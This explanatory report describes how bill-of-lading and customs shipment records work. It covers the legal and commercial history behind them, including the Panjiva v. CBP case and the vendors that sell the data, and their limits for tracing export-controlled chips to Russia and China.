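# Bill-of-lading and shipment-level trade records for tracing controlled electronics

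## What a shipment record contains

A shipment-level trade record is a row of data describing one consignment of goods crossing a border. A typical row lists the sender, the receiver, a description of the goods, their weight, and the places and dates of loading and arrival. Some rows add a product code, a price and a brand. Official trade statistics, by contrast, are monthly totals for a product and a country, with no company names. The rows come from documents that carriers and traders give to customs, and where the law allows it, trade-data vendors collect, clean and sell the records. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, journalists and researchers have searched these databases for Western chips reaching Russian importers, and later for Nvidia processors bound for China, where American law restricts their sale.

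Such a row is a copy of part of someone's paperwork, not a description of a sale. Its value as evidence depends on which document it comes from, who filled in that document and whether anyone checked it.

### One consignment and its papers

Consider a hypothetical but ordinary sale. A trading company in Hong Kong sells 12,000 microcontrollers (small processors used in cars and washing machines) to an importer in Moscow. An American company designed and branded the chips, and a factory in Malaysia made them. They will be shipped by air from Istanbul, where the trading company has a warehouse.

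The seller writes a commercial invoice that lists the buyer's name, the goods and the price. The buyer checks it because they have to pay it, and customs officers may ask for it when they doubt a declared value. Outsiders seldom see it, although it is the document that describes the sale most directly.

The next record is the transport document, which is an air waybill for air cargo and a bill of lading, naming the sender, the receiver and the goods, for sea cargo. Chips tend to travel by air, so Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues (2021) chose furniture over semiconductors as a test case in *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research*, a Federal Reserve study of American sea records. The sender supplies most of the document's information about the goods. The airline then enters the waybill in its manifest, the list of everything aboard one aircraft, and sends the manifest to customs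 in the country of arrival. For long flights into the United States, the deadline is four hours before arrival, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic information for air cargo required in advance of arrival*.

The traders file their own customs declarations. The exporter, or a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others), files an export declaration in the country the goods leave, and the importer or its broker files an import declaration in the country where they arrive. Both usually carry a product code and a value, because governments use these to charge duty and compile statistics. Chips that pass through the Istanbul warehouse can have one set of papers for entering Turkey and another for leaving it, and a database of Russian imports would hold only the records of the last leg.

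Carriers and customs officials check shipment records less than the number of documents suggests. The American rule for sea cargo, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inward manifest; information required; alternative forms* (2025), lets a carrier that has not opened the container state that the quantity and description rest on the "shipper's load and count", and that it has no reason to think them false. The air rule lets a filer who cannot reasonably verify another party's information pass on what it reasonably believes to be true. The sea rule leaves carriers, importers and brokers to reconcile the carrier's manifest with the importer's declaration, and customs compares the two itself only in a later audit. A ship's master who files a false manifest risks civil penalties and a further $5,000 in damages per violation, but only for violations that customs discovers.

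### The fields

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists the 22 items that American customs releases from inbound sea manifests. They include the names and addresses of three parties, the ports, the vessel, an estimated arrival date, the weight, the number of packages and a description. The list has no field for value, HS code, brand or country of manufacture. Customs declarations often have all four, so a database built from declarations may support conclusions that one built from manifests can't, even if the two look alike on a vendor's screen.

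The **shipper** is the party named as sending the goods. It may be the manufacturer, a reseller, or a logistics firm that has never owned them.

The **consignee** is the party named as receiving the goods, and may pass them on the next day. When a bill makes the cargo deliverable "to order of" a bank that is securing payment, the American sea rule requires the carrier to report the bank as consignee and put any other commercial party on the bill in the **notify party** field. That field is for whoever the carrier must tell when the goods arrive, and it can be the only one that names the real buyer. Since 21 November 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection has required more data for the security screening of air cargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Data Required for Air Cargo Shipments* lists the additions, which include a separate "ship-to party" and the place where someone packed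 or will collect the shipment. Evidently officers were not learning enough from the shipper and consignee lines about where cargo came from and where it was going.

The **description of goods** is free text. American rules require a precise description or a six-digit product code and do not allow "general cargo" or "freight of all kinds", but a phrase like "integrated circuits" can describe either a part worth a few cents or an AI processor.

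That product code is the **HS code**, from the Harmonized System that customs authorities use worldwide. Countries add their own digits after the sixth. The United States has separate schedules for imports and exports, but the first six digits for a given product always match, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Exporting With Import Classification Numbers* (2018) explains. The trader chooses the code in a customs declaration, but in American sea data the vendor usually assigns it. Flaaen and colleagues describe how Panjiva, the S&P Global database they used, looks for codes that shippers typed into the description and otherwise uses an algorithm to infer one from the words. Searching such data by HS code therefore relies mostly on the vendor's guesses, and one bill may also cover many different products.

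Some countries' customs declarations have a separate field for the **brand or manufacturer**. In a bill of lading, it appears only if someone wrote it into the description.

**Quantity** needs care because it often counts boxes rather than the items inside them. In the American sea rule's example, the carrier should report a container holding 10 pallets with 200 cartons as 200. **Weight** is more dependable in that almost every American sea record includes it. It is also a decent check on the rest of the row. For example, 12,000 microcontrollers in their packaging weigh some tens of kilograms, so if the row gives two tonnes, either it contains an error or the box holds something else as well.

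The **declared value** in a customs declaration is the trader's own figure. American bills of lading need not state one, and Flaaen and colleagues found the value missing from about 68% of Panjiva's import records for 2021. Most of the values present are estimates, made by multiplying the weight by an average price for that type of product. Such estimates may be tolerable for bananas, but they are close to useless for chips because the price per kilogram varies enormously.

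**Ports** are recorded for a single journey. The American air rule defines the airport of origin as the one where the shipment began its air trip to the United States, so cargo flying from Hong Kong through Narita in Japan keeps Hong Kong as its origin. The rule does not cover earlier trips, so if the goods had first gone to a warehouse in Japan and left later on a new waybill, the origin would presumably be Narita.

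**Dates** also differ with the document. One country's records give the date of departure, while another's give the date of arrival or the date a declaration was filed. When India locked down in March 2020, its recorded exports to the United States fell at once, but American records of the same trade fell about four weeks later. Anyone matching export rows with import rows has to allow for such a gap.

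### The carrier's bill and the forwarder's bill

Forwarders usually combine small consignments from several customers into one booking, which produces two levels of documents. The carrier issues one master bill (or master air waybill) to the forwarder, and the forwarder issues a house bill to each customer.

House bills name the real parties to a shipment. On a master bill, American rules accept the forwarder's name as shipper and a forwarder, another carrier or a container station as consignee. The same rules don't accept a forwarder's name as shipper on a house bill and require the vendor, supplier, manufacturer or a similar party. On a master air waybill, "Consolidation" is enough to describe the goods. The customs regulation *Separate entries for consolidated shipments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes the "nominal consignee" of the combined cargo from the "ultimate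 consignees" who want the goods.

Practice has been looser. *Aircraft; Outward Manifest; Consolidated Shipments; House Air Waybills*, a 2004 US customs ruling, answered a query about a forwarder that had combined exports from different senders and listed itself as both shipper and consignee on the master air waybill. The forwarder's manifest did not cover all the separate shipments in the consolidation. Someone reading only the master waybill would have concluded that the forwarder was shipping goods to itself.

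Flaaen and colleagues ranked American consignees by container volume in 2020, and seven of the top ten were carriers, forwarders or brokers (they count eight in their text). The others were Dole, Chiquita and Samsung. The forwarder Expeditors International ranked first, with 5% of all volume. Almost all of this is ordinary commerce, but a buyer that wants to hide its identity doesn't need to forge anything, because a routine booking through a forwarder may already keep its name off the carrier's bill.

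### Seller, place of dispatch, place of manufacture, brand

The Istanbul consignment might leave these traces in three documents:

| | Import declaration in Moscow | Forwarder's (house) air waybill | Carrier's (master) air waybill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hong Kong trading company | Hong Kong trading company | Forwarder in Istanbul |
| Receiver | Moscow importer | Moscow importer | Forwarder's partner in Moscow |
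| Goods | Microcontrollers, HS 8542.31 | "Integrated circuits" | "Consolidation" |
| Sent from | Turkey | Istanbul | Istanbul |
| Made in | Malaysia | no entry | no entry |
| Brand | American brand | no entry | no entry |
| Quantity | 12,000 pieces | 6 cartons | 31 cartons, with other customers' goods |
| Weight | 24 kg | 24 kg | 410 kg |
| Value | $54,000 | no entry | no entry |

A Malaysian factory made the chips, which carry an American brand. A Hong Kong company sold them, and they were shipped from Turkey. Only the declaration records all four facts, and a hurried reader can still misinterpret it. The headline "American company sells chips to Russia" would be false because the Hong Kong company made the sale, and the brand's owner may have sold the parts to a distributor years earlier and lost track of them. Calling them "Turkish chips" confuses where they were shipped from with where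 they were made. A reader with only the master waybill would have no one to accuse but the forwarder.

Place of dispatch also misleads on a large scale. Domballe (2024), in *Navigating sanctions evasion*, looked at Russia's imports of the goods Western governments most want to keep from its arms industry. Air freight carried 29% of that trade in 2023, up from 6% in 2021, and more than 88% of the air freight had Istanbul's new airport as its place of loading. These figures are good evidence about the route, but they don't show who sold the goods or where they were made.

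Even the "made in" country is a simplification, because the declaration has room for only one, and a chip is often designed in one country, fabricated on a silicon wafer in another and packaged in a third.

### The export controls in outline

Whether any of this trade was illegal depends on rules that mostly come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. These rules also cover re-export, which means sending goods from one foreign country to another, and some products made entirely outside the United States with American technology, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. The Hong Kong company in the example can therefore break US law even if it does nothing in the United States.

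Controls on Russia tightened sharply from 24 February 2022. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom on a common list to show companies which items mattered most. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50 six-digit HS codes in four tiers. The first two tiers hold nine codes for electronics such as processors, memory chips and radio modules, which investigators have found in Russian missiles and drones. Sending any listed item to Russia or Belarus requires a licence, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023).

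The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. An unlicensed shipment to one of them is a violation whether or not the exporter knew. A researcher can compare these names directly with the consignee field, which makes the list the easiest control to test against shipment records. The comparison misses goods sent through an unlisted intermediary, which BIS describes as a routine Russian tactic.

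The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first issued controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, and has changed them often. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered exports to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, provided the chips come directly from the United States and the exporter meets a list of conditions. They still presume refusal for more powerful chips and for re-exports. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

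The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. It also requires a licence for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

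The headquarters test is hard to apply using shipment records. A delivery address in Kuala Lumpur is not enough to determine whether the sale needed a licence, because that can depend on who owns the consignee, and no field in the record gives the owner. The date matters nearly as much. Two rows for processors entering Malaysia, identical except that one is from October 2026 and the other from December, fall under different rules, and neither would normally show whether the sender held a licence.

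### Why an HS code is not a control category

American controls mostly use their own numbering system. An Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, has five characters: a digit for the broad category, a letter for the type of item and three digits for the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Classify your item* calls it "entirely unrelated" to a customs code. Customs codes broadly sort goods by what they are, whereas an ECCN can depend on how well they perform. The ECCN for advanced AI chips, 3A090, uses a measure called total processing performance, and the January 2026 rule sets the thresholds for case-by-case review at a score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. No customs form has a field for either number. Goods that BIS regulates but that have no entry of their own are classed as EAR99 and seldom need a licence except for restricted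 destinations, users or uses.

Customs codes and export control numbers do not match one to one. The 50 customs codes on the common high priority list cover EAR99 goods as well as items under 27 different ECCNs, including 3A090. The same problem exists in Europe. Shipping Solutions, an export-software company, reports from the European Commission's conversion table that control number 5A002 corresponds to 70 customs classifications, and customs code 8517.62 to eight control numbers.

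Russia is a partial exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote some of its Russian controls directly in customs codes, and a single rule, *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus*, added 522 of them. If those goods fall under American jurisdiction, an accurate six-digit code in a Russian import record is enough to show that the controls applied, whereas a six-digit code is not enough to show this for an AI chip bound for China.

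Shipment records also often lack accurate product codes. In *U.S. FinCEN & BIS High Priority Items List* (2023), S&P Global searched American export bills of lading for the nine electronics codes in the list's first two tiers. Few trade documents had an HS code, so the company searched by keyword instead, but the official descriptions bore very little resemblance to what shippers write. "Semiconductor" worked well as a keyword, but "transceiver module" worked poorly because shippers use other terms. "Capacitor" returned too many results because the list covers tantalum and multilayer ceramic types, while many of the bills were for aluminium electrolytic capacitors and motor start capacitors. A keyword search can thus both miss controlled goods and include harmless ones, and narrowing the keywords to exclude harmless goods tends to miss more of the controlled ones.

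S&P Global also found brand names in the descriptions, including Nvidia and AMD, although the official list gives no reason to look for them. Brand names help in finding candidates, but they don't distinguish Nvidia's gaming graphics cards from its data-centre processors. A model number does, because anyone can use it to look up the chip's performance and compare it with the thresholds, but it appears only if the person who filled in the form chose to include it.

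## How shipping records became a commercial product, to 2021

A country's disclosure law determines whether anyone outside its customs service can search customs forms for a model number. American law makes public the manifests of arriving ships but not those of aircraft, partly because of a drafting mistake Congress made in 1996. This makes chips harder to trace, because they tend to be shipped by air. Data vendors built their business on the American sea records and later added records from other countries, often without explaining how they got them.

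### The American disclosure law

Section 431 of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 required the master of every vessel arriving in the United States to carry a manifest with details of the voyage and cargo. The Act defined "vessel" to include watercraft and expressly exclude aircraft. In 1984 Congress required these manifest items to be public: the names and addresses of the importer and its foreign shipper, the general character of the cargo, the number of packages and their weight, the ship, the ports, and the country of origin. An importer could keep the names private by filing a certificate every two years. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reviewed this history in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) because the case depended on what Congress did next.

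Congress amended the disclosure clause twice in 1996. On 2 July, an anti-counterfeiting law inserted "vessel or aircraft" before "manifest" and added aircraft and airports to the clause's list. The Senate Judiciary Committee had called the distinction between sea and air cargo "unwarranted and out-of-date". On 11 October, a law making technical corrections ordered the replacement of "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest", but the July law had already changed that phrase to "such vessel or aircraft manifest". The editors of the US Code printed "a vessel vessel or aircraft manifest" with the footnote "So in original", and the clause still reads that way.

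The July law also added the trademarks on goods or packages to the items open to the public, as the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* now shows. Chip researchers would have liked this information, but none of the 22 fields that customs releases from ship manifests is for trademarks.

### Panjiva v. Customs and Border Protection

In January 2015 ImportGenius, an Arizona vendor, asked US Customs and Border Protection for the public parts of the manifests of all aircraft that arrived in the first seven months of 2014. The agency refused in October 2016 and rejected an appeal in September 2017. Panjiva, a New York competitor, asked in January 2017 for five days of aircraft manifests. The two companies sued together in October 2017, before Panjiva had received an answer.

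The companies argued that the clause plainly covers aircraft and that the doubled "vessel" is a minor slip of syntax. They said judges have no reason to consult committee reports about what Congress meant if the text is clear. They also cited the principle that courts should give effect to every word of a law. The list of public items still mentions aircraft and airports, and those words would have no effect if the clause covered only ships. Finally, courts are reluctant to find that Congress has repealed a law without saying so, and the October amendment never mentioned aircraft.

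The government answered that the October amendment was a clumsy attempt to limit the clause to ships. Its best evidence was a Senate Finance Committee report stating that the amendment would clarify that the section refers to vessel manifests "and not to other types of manifests". The report included a marked-up version of the new text.

On 17 September 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the vendors' claim. The court found problems with both readings of the law. The government's reading made the words "aircraft" and "airport" in the list redundant, while the vendors' reading gave the whole October amendment no effect. The judges could not apply the amendment literally, because removing the words "such" and "manifest" separately would leave a nonsensical clause about information contained in a "vessel or aircraft". They chose the government's reading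 because they considered a few redundant words better than an amendment with no effect, and because they thought the committee report settled what Congress had wanted. This meant accepting that Congress had reversed itself in three months, but the court wrote that "Congress is permitted a U-turn".

The result could have gone the other way, since a federal court in Minnesota had read the same clause as covering aircraft in October 2018. The notes in the U.S. Code also suggest that Congress may not have meant to reverse itself. They give the October amendment effect from 8 December 1993, the date of an earlier rewrite of the section, so its drafters may have been correcting that older text without noticing the July change. If so, nobody in Congress considered whether to close the aircraft manifests again. The later ruling still has the advantage of giving the October amendment some effect.

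Since 2008, a separate U.S. Customs and Border Protection regulation has exempted from disclosure the advance electronic cargo data that carriers submit for air, rail and truck shipments, unless the owner of the information agrees in writing to its release. Access to air records now depends on new legislation. The Manifest Modernization Act, first introduced in 2023, would extend disclosure to air, rail and road cargo. Members of Congress reintroduced it in 2025 but had not voted on it by December, according to ImportGenius' *2025 in review* (2025). ImportGenius' chief executive testified for the bill, which would give the company more records to sell.

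### What customs releases and what it withholds

Customs sells its data on arriving ships to anyone, at production cost. The August 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations still describes a daily CD-ROM sent by first-class mail. Accredited journalists may also examine the actual manifests, an older privilege that other members of the public don't have.

Customs deletes the names and addresses of the shipper, the consignee and the notify party when an importer asks for confidentiality. The importer doesn't have to show that disclosure would harm it, and one request can cover all of its foreign suppliers. A request lasts two years and then needs renewing. Since March 2024 customs has also had to remove personal details such as passport numbers.

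An importer that wants to stay hidden must renew its request and cover every name it uses. Walmart apparently has not always done so. In an October 2022 revision of their Federal Reserve study, Flaaen and colleagues plotted Walmart's monthly shipments in Panjiva's data. Recorded shipments stay close to zero for years at a time but jump briefly in 2007 and 2012, probably because requests had lapsed. They jump again in 2018, when "Walmart Inc. Bentonville" began to appear as a consignee, and fall back in mid-2019, presumably after a request for that name. Records with misspelt names also slip through. A researcher who finds no records for a company may therefore find some under a variant of its name, or in the months after a request lapsed.

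The rule is stricter for ships leaving the United States. People may copy the shipper's name and address, the general character of the cargo, the packages and weight, the vessel or carrier, and the ports and country of destination. They may not copy the consignee's name from an outward manifest "or any other papers". The American shipper can also ask customs to withhold its name for two years.

If a Texas company sends processors to Hong Kong by air, there is no public record. If it sends them by sea, the record may name the Texas company but not the buyer in Hong Kong. By value, 43% of American exports to China went by air in 2019 and 49% by ship, as Flaaen and colleagues report from Census data. Anyone trying to identify a foreign buyer of American electronics has to search the importing country's records, and the same gap is part of the reason AI servers are so hard to trace.

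The US government has the buyer's name from the export declaration, which exporters file electronically. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* makes these declarations confidential. Federal agencies may use them for statistics, export control and prosecutions, but officials who disclose them without authority face civil penalties. Even the exporter may not give its official filing to a journalist or a foreign government. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information if secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. An earlier version of the rule, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Confidential information, Shipper's Export Declarations*, also barred people from copying the declaration's contents onto ship manifests, because parts of those manifests could become public.

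### The vendors and their methods

The American sea records cost little and every vendor gets the same ones, so vendors compete on what they add. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* (Godsey and Lincy, 2017) compared four vendors for the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group. Datamyne dated from 1992 and had just become part of Descartes, a Canadian logistics-software company. PIERS then belonged to the data company IHS, and has shared an owner with Panjiva since IHS Markit merged with S&P Global in 2022. Godsey and Lincy say Panjiva and ImportGenius were both founded in 2006. The Indian company Export Genius sells similar records.

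ImportGenius charged around $100 a month for ten searches a day of the last three months of American imports. A Datamyne subscription, at over $600, allowed unlimited searches of two years of imports and exports. Six months of American data in bulk could cost $25,000, and foreign data could cost more. ImportGenius subscriptions now start at $199 a month, and the company sells data on other countries separately for each country, according to its *Search global import and export records*. A newspaper or a small research group can afford such a subscription, which helps explain why so much of the work on controlled goods has come from outside government.

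Arms-control researchers were using the records well before 2022. In 2009 the Wisconsin Project found that China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, then under an American import ban, had made dozens of sales to the United States through a subordinate company not previously linked to it. The US Treasury added the new name to its sanctions list. In 2016 Project Alpha, at King's College London, combined trade records with Pakistani academic papers, diplomatic cables and other sources, and concluded that Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes relied on at least 20 trading companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, Dubai and Singapore. It also tried to distinguish knowing suppliers from unwitting ones by checking whether the records named the real Pakistani organisation or a front company. Godsey and Lincy recount both cases. The investigations of Russian chip imports after 2022 used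 much the same approach on far more data.

Vendors obtain US manifest data from customs under the Freedom of Information Act and load it daily. Updates for other countries usually come monthly, and in 2017 Panjiva's ran about two months late. ImportGenius' *Frequently asked questions* describes the foreign data only as "legally obtained and proprietary". The company licenses records from government agencies, non-profit organisations and private data services. Foreign datasets often contain more information than the American one. Most of ImportGenius's include a declared value, and they cover a mix of air, sea and land shipments.

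**Merging names.** One company may appear in the raw data under dozens of spellings. Panjiva separates each party's name from its address, matches likely variants and misspellings, and gives them all one identity number. It can then link some of these identities to corporate records, and S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva* advertises data on parent companies and subsidiaries alongside the shipments. Flaaen and colleagues found that this link existed for only 10–15% of the shippers and consignees in American import data. ImportGenius uses machine learning to standardise importers' names, but only in its American import records, so anyone searching its Russian or Indian records has to try different spellings by hand. In its *Summer 2023 Trade Maritime Update* (2023), Sayari offers shipments as a graph as well as a spreadsheet, and markets the product to people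 investigating sanctions evasion and money laundering.

Software that merges variants of a company's name can fail to recognise one, causing the researcher to miss some shipments. It can also join two companies with similar names, and the researcher may then accuse the wrong one, so it is worth checking the original name and address before publishing anything.

Vendors also supply fields that the documents lack, mainly product codes, values and container volumes. ImportGenius advertises AI classification by HS code at "80%+ confidence". Even if that means four codes in five are right, the codes are weak evidence about a narrow category such as processors, because if even a small share of millions of ordinary shipments are misclassified as processors, they can outnumber the real ones. Raw records also need cleaning. About 4% of shipments in the American import data share a bill-of-lading number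 with another shipment, and some of these are probably duplicates that would inflate totals.

### How complete the American data are

Flaaen and colleagues tested Panjiva's coverage by comparing it with official figures. They first set its counts of shipments and containers for 2009–2021 beside the Census Bureau's value for containerised sea imports, and the lines moved closely together. Then they compared the volume arriving at individual ports in 2019 with the ports' own counts, in TEU, the standard unit equal to one twenty-foot container:

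| Port | Panjiva, million TEU | Port's own figure, million TEU |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.63 | 4.71 |
| Long Beach | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Newark | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Savannah | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| Seattle and Tacoma | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Houston | 1.23 | 1.24 |

Five of the six are within about 3%, and Panjiva's figure for Seattle and Tacoma is 9% too high. By weight, Panjiva matches the Census figures much less closely for some individual ports. It is 71% above the Census figure for Los Angeles and 34% below for Long Beach, although the combined figures for these two neighbouring ports agree to within 1%. Evidently the two sources list some cargo under different ports, so the totals are sound but the port field is less reliable.

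Panjiva's data are also available sooner than official monthly statistics, which take more than 30 days. About three-quarters of a month's container volume is in the database by the end of that month, and nearly all of it is there one or two weeks later.

These tests show that vendors receive records for nearly all the containers, but not that a reader can identify who shipped them. In the 2022 revision, Flaaen and colleagues found no shipper identity in 34% of the 2021 import records and no consignee identity in 19%. Companies' confidentiality requests are a major cause, and they may not be random. The study suggests that companies may be keener to hide new suppliers, which could reveal trade secrets, than old ones that competitors already know about. If so, the missing names would often be the ones most useful to someone looking for new routes around a sanction. The tests also don't show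 how well the records cover electronics in particular, since they compare sea cargo only with sea cargo.

The two versions of the study also differ enough to worry anyone who relies on a single download. The share of 2020 import records without a consignee identity was 12.3% in the September 2021 version and 19.9% in the revision a year later. For 2010, the share without a product code rose from 5% to 38.7%, which the revision attributes to a problem with the data feed. The estimated fall in the number of foreign suppliers per American importer in April 2020, compared with a year earlier, shrank from over 35% to about 10%. Changes in method may explain some of these differences, but the underlying records for a past year had clearly changed too. It is sensible to keep a dated copy of any rows that support an accusation.

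The US Census Bureau has a better dataset, a confidential trade database that covers every mode of transport, includes values and proper product codes, and does not let companies withdraw their names. Researchers need the Bureau's approval to use it, wait nearly two years for the data, and may not publish anything about an identifiable company. The database also identifies each foreign supplier only by a code made from the first few letters of its name and address. It suits economists very well, but these limits make it almost no help in finding out who supplied whom.

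### Which countries' records are for sale

American records don't cover sales from Hong Kong to Moscow, so most work on diverted chips depends on other countries' customs data. In 2022, Panjiva offered data from 17 countries, most of them in Latin America, because its customers mainly wanted to find suppliers and watch competitors. Investigators had to use whatever other data was on the market.

The table covers the places that matter most for controlled electronics. "Route" means how the vendor gets the records, whether through an official sale, a local partner or a leak. ImportGenius's entries reflect its current list of countries, which includes some added after 2021.

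| Jurisdiction | Are records with company names for sale? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes: ImportGenius; also Datamyne in 2017 | Not confirmed |
| India | Yes: ImportGenius; also Panjiva, and Datamyne and PIERS in 2017 | Not confirmed |
| Vietnam | Yes: ImportGenius, since 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Indonesia | Yes: ImportGenius, since 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Turkey | Yes: ImportGenius | Not confirmed |
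| Kazakhstan | Yes: ImportGenius | Not confirmed |
| Malaysia | Not confirmed; not on ImportGenius's list | Not confirmed |
| Mainland China | Panjiva's records stop in 2018; no current seller confirmed | Local partner, from 2013 |
| Hong Kong | Not confirmed; not on ImportGenius's list | Not confirmed |
| Taiwan | Not confirmed; not on ImportGenius's list | Not confirmed |
| Singapore | Not confirmed; not on ImportGenius's list | Not confirmed |
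| United Arab Emirates | Not confirmed; not on ImportGenius's list | Not confirmed |

A "yes" does not mean that the records are complete or the supply is steady, and the Russian data in particular declined after 2023. A place missing from one vendor's list may be on another's. Hong Kong, Singapore and the Emirates are all missing from the lists, which is notable because Project Alpha had found Pakistan's suppliers in Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Goods that pass through one of these places are visible mainly when they reach a country whose records are for sale.

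The route is clear only in the Chinese case. Vendors have no reason to advertise a leak, so their silence about the other cases is hard to interpret. A state can also disclose the records itself. Godsey and Lincy describe how Pakistan's tax authority put the manifests of arriving ships on its website, where they were free to search and named both parties.

### The end of named Chinese records

For about five years, subscribers could buy Chinese trade records that named companies and were close to what someone tracing AI chips would want today. In May 2013 Panjiva announced a partnership with Export to China (ETCN), a Chinese trade-information platform, that gave Panjiva exclusive rights to publish ETCN's data in searchable form (SupplyChainBrain, *Panjiva Offers Chinese Trade Data on Searchable Platform*, 2013). ETCN got the data from the Chinese government, and it described about 200,000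 companies (Supply Chain Management Review, *Panjiva partnership opens doors for global trade professionals*). The data covered trade with every country and gave the mode of transport, including air. Panjiva later expanded it to more than 375,000 companies, nearly 100,000 of them Chinese importers, and SupplyChainBrain listed integrated circuits among the top classes of goods those importers bought.

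In 2016, C4ADS, a Washington research group working with the Asan Institute in South Korea, used Panjiva to study a Chinese conglomerate run by Ma Xiaohong. One of her companies bought 99.9% of its imports from North Korea and sent 78% of its exports there, in trade worth over $500 million. At least two of the shipments were of aluminium oxide, which can be used in uranium enrichment. The US Treasury then sanctioned Ma and the Justice Department indicted her, as Godsey and Lincy recount.

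The supply of Chinese records stopped in 2018. Flaaen and colleagues found that Panjiva has no records of Chinese exports to the United States after March of that year. *Analyze Global Trade Data with Panjiva*, a guide from WRDS, the University of Pennsylvania's research-data service, gives the Chinese coverage as 2011–2018. In December 2025, ImportGenius still listed China among the countries that keep their trade data closed.

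The reason it stopped is less certain. Flaaen and colleagues link the closure to rising tension with the United States. China's customs administration also stopped publishing detailed statistics by commodity and country in March 2018, and officials blamed technical problems, according to the Asia Society. Zhou and Yep (2018), analysts at S&P Global, reported speculation that customs was investigating illegal data distributors. Five days later, Reuters' *China audit office tells customs selling trade data is a 'problem'* (2018) reported that China's National Audit Office had found that customs took in 5.6 million yuan (about $865,000) in 2016 and 2017 for providing data to outside buyers, and another 11.2 million yuan for providing import and export data to trade companies. The audit office ordered customs to fix this. China Cuslink, a company that customs operates, had been compiling and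 selling the data.

The audit may have been one part of a wider tightening that had already begun, since Panjiva's data appear to end a few months before the audit report came out. The timing alone does not show that the audit was the cause. The delayed releases were statistics without company names, and no published order covers ETCN's records.

Chinese customs later restored a narrower service. From 31 March 2019 it would supply statistics free to anyone who applied, under a circular summarised in LexisNexis China's *GAC* (2019). Applicants can ask for the product, amount, date, means of transport and countries involved. They can also ask where the Chinese trader is registered and for its ownership type, such as state-owned or private, but the trader's name is not among the items listed.

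### Doubts about where the records come from

Godsey and Lincy judged all four vendors' data to be reliable because it came from official sources, but their evidence for this was mostly the vendors' own websites and brochures. Those materials are not always consistent. ImportGenius advertises that every dataset comes directly from government customs agencies, but its FAQ also mentions private data services. The same advertising page gives the size of its holdings as both 7.5 billion and 3.3 billion records. It also says the data is admissible in federal court, which is plausible for American manifests because they are public records. Whether a court would accept a Russian or Vietnamese record would presumably depend on whether someone could explain how the vendor got it.

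This matters for accuracy as well as for law. If a dataset has passed from a customs office through a broker to a vendor, any of them could have dropped rows, altered a field or added guesses, and the subscriber sees only the last version. The best protection is to check the rows against an independent source, such as the other country's records or a company's own invoices. Outsiders may struggle to repeat the work because bulk-purchase terms can limit how widely the buyer may share the data.

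Using foreign records raises an ethical problem, because most of the useful ones are customs declarations, which the United States keeps secret for its own exporters. An American official who disclosed such filings without authority would face penalties. If an official in Moscow or Hanoi sold them on the side, the Western subscriber is helping to pay for a similar breach, and the official or broker who supplied them may face prosecution if someone traces the leak. None of this makes the records false, and exposing the suppliers of a missile factory may well justify using them. But anyone who publishes findings based on them should at least name the vendor and explain what they know about the source.

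## 2022: the first tracing of Western chips into Russia

Journalists began searching Russian customs records in earnest because Ukrainian soldiers were finding foreign-made components in Russian weapons. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 captured or recovered Russian systems ranging from cruise missiles to air defences. It counted more than 450 foreign-made components. American companies made about two-thirds of them, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* (2022), and two companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western parts. Many of the components cost a few dollars and are also used in microwave ovens. But more than 80 of the chips had been under American export control since at least 2014, so sending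 them to Russia would have required a licence.

Taking a missile apart reveals who made a chip, but not who sold it or when. One Texas Instruments chip from a 9M727 cruise missile was dated 1988. In *America's Hidden Tool is Hobbling Russia's War Machine with Multilateral Impact*, US deputy secretary of commerce Don Graves pointed out in early 2023 that most of the Western parts found in 2022 dated from before 2014, and that some might be counterfeit. Such chips could have reached a Russian factory long before the war, through several distributors, some of them selling legally. Customs records from 2022 could not show how those chips got there, but they could show who was still supplying the same brands.

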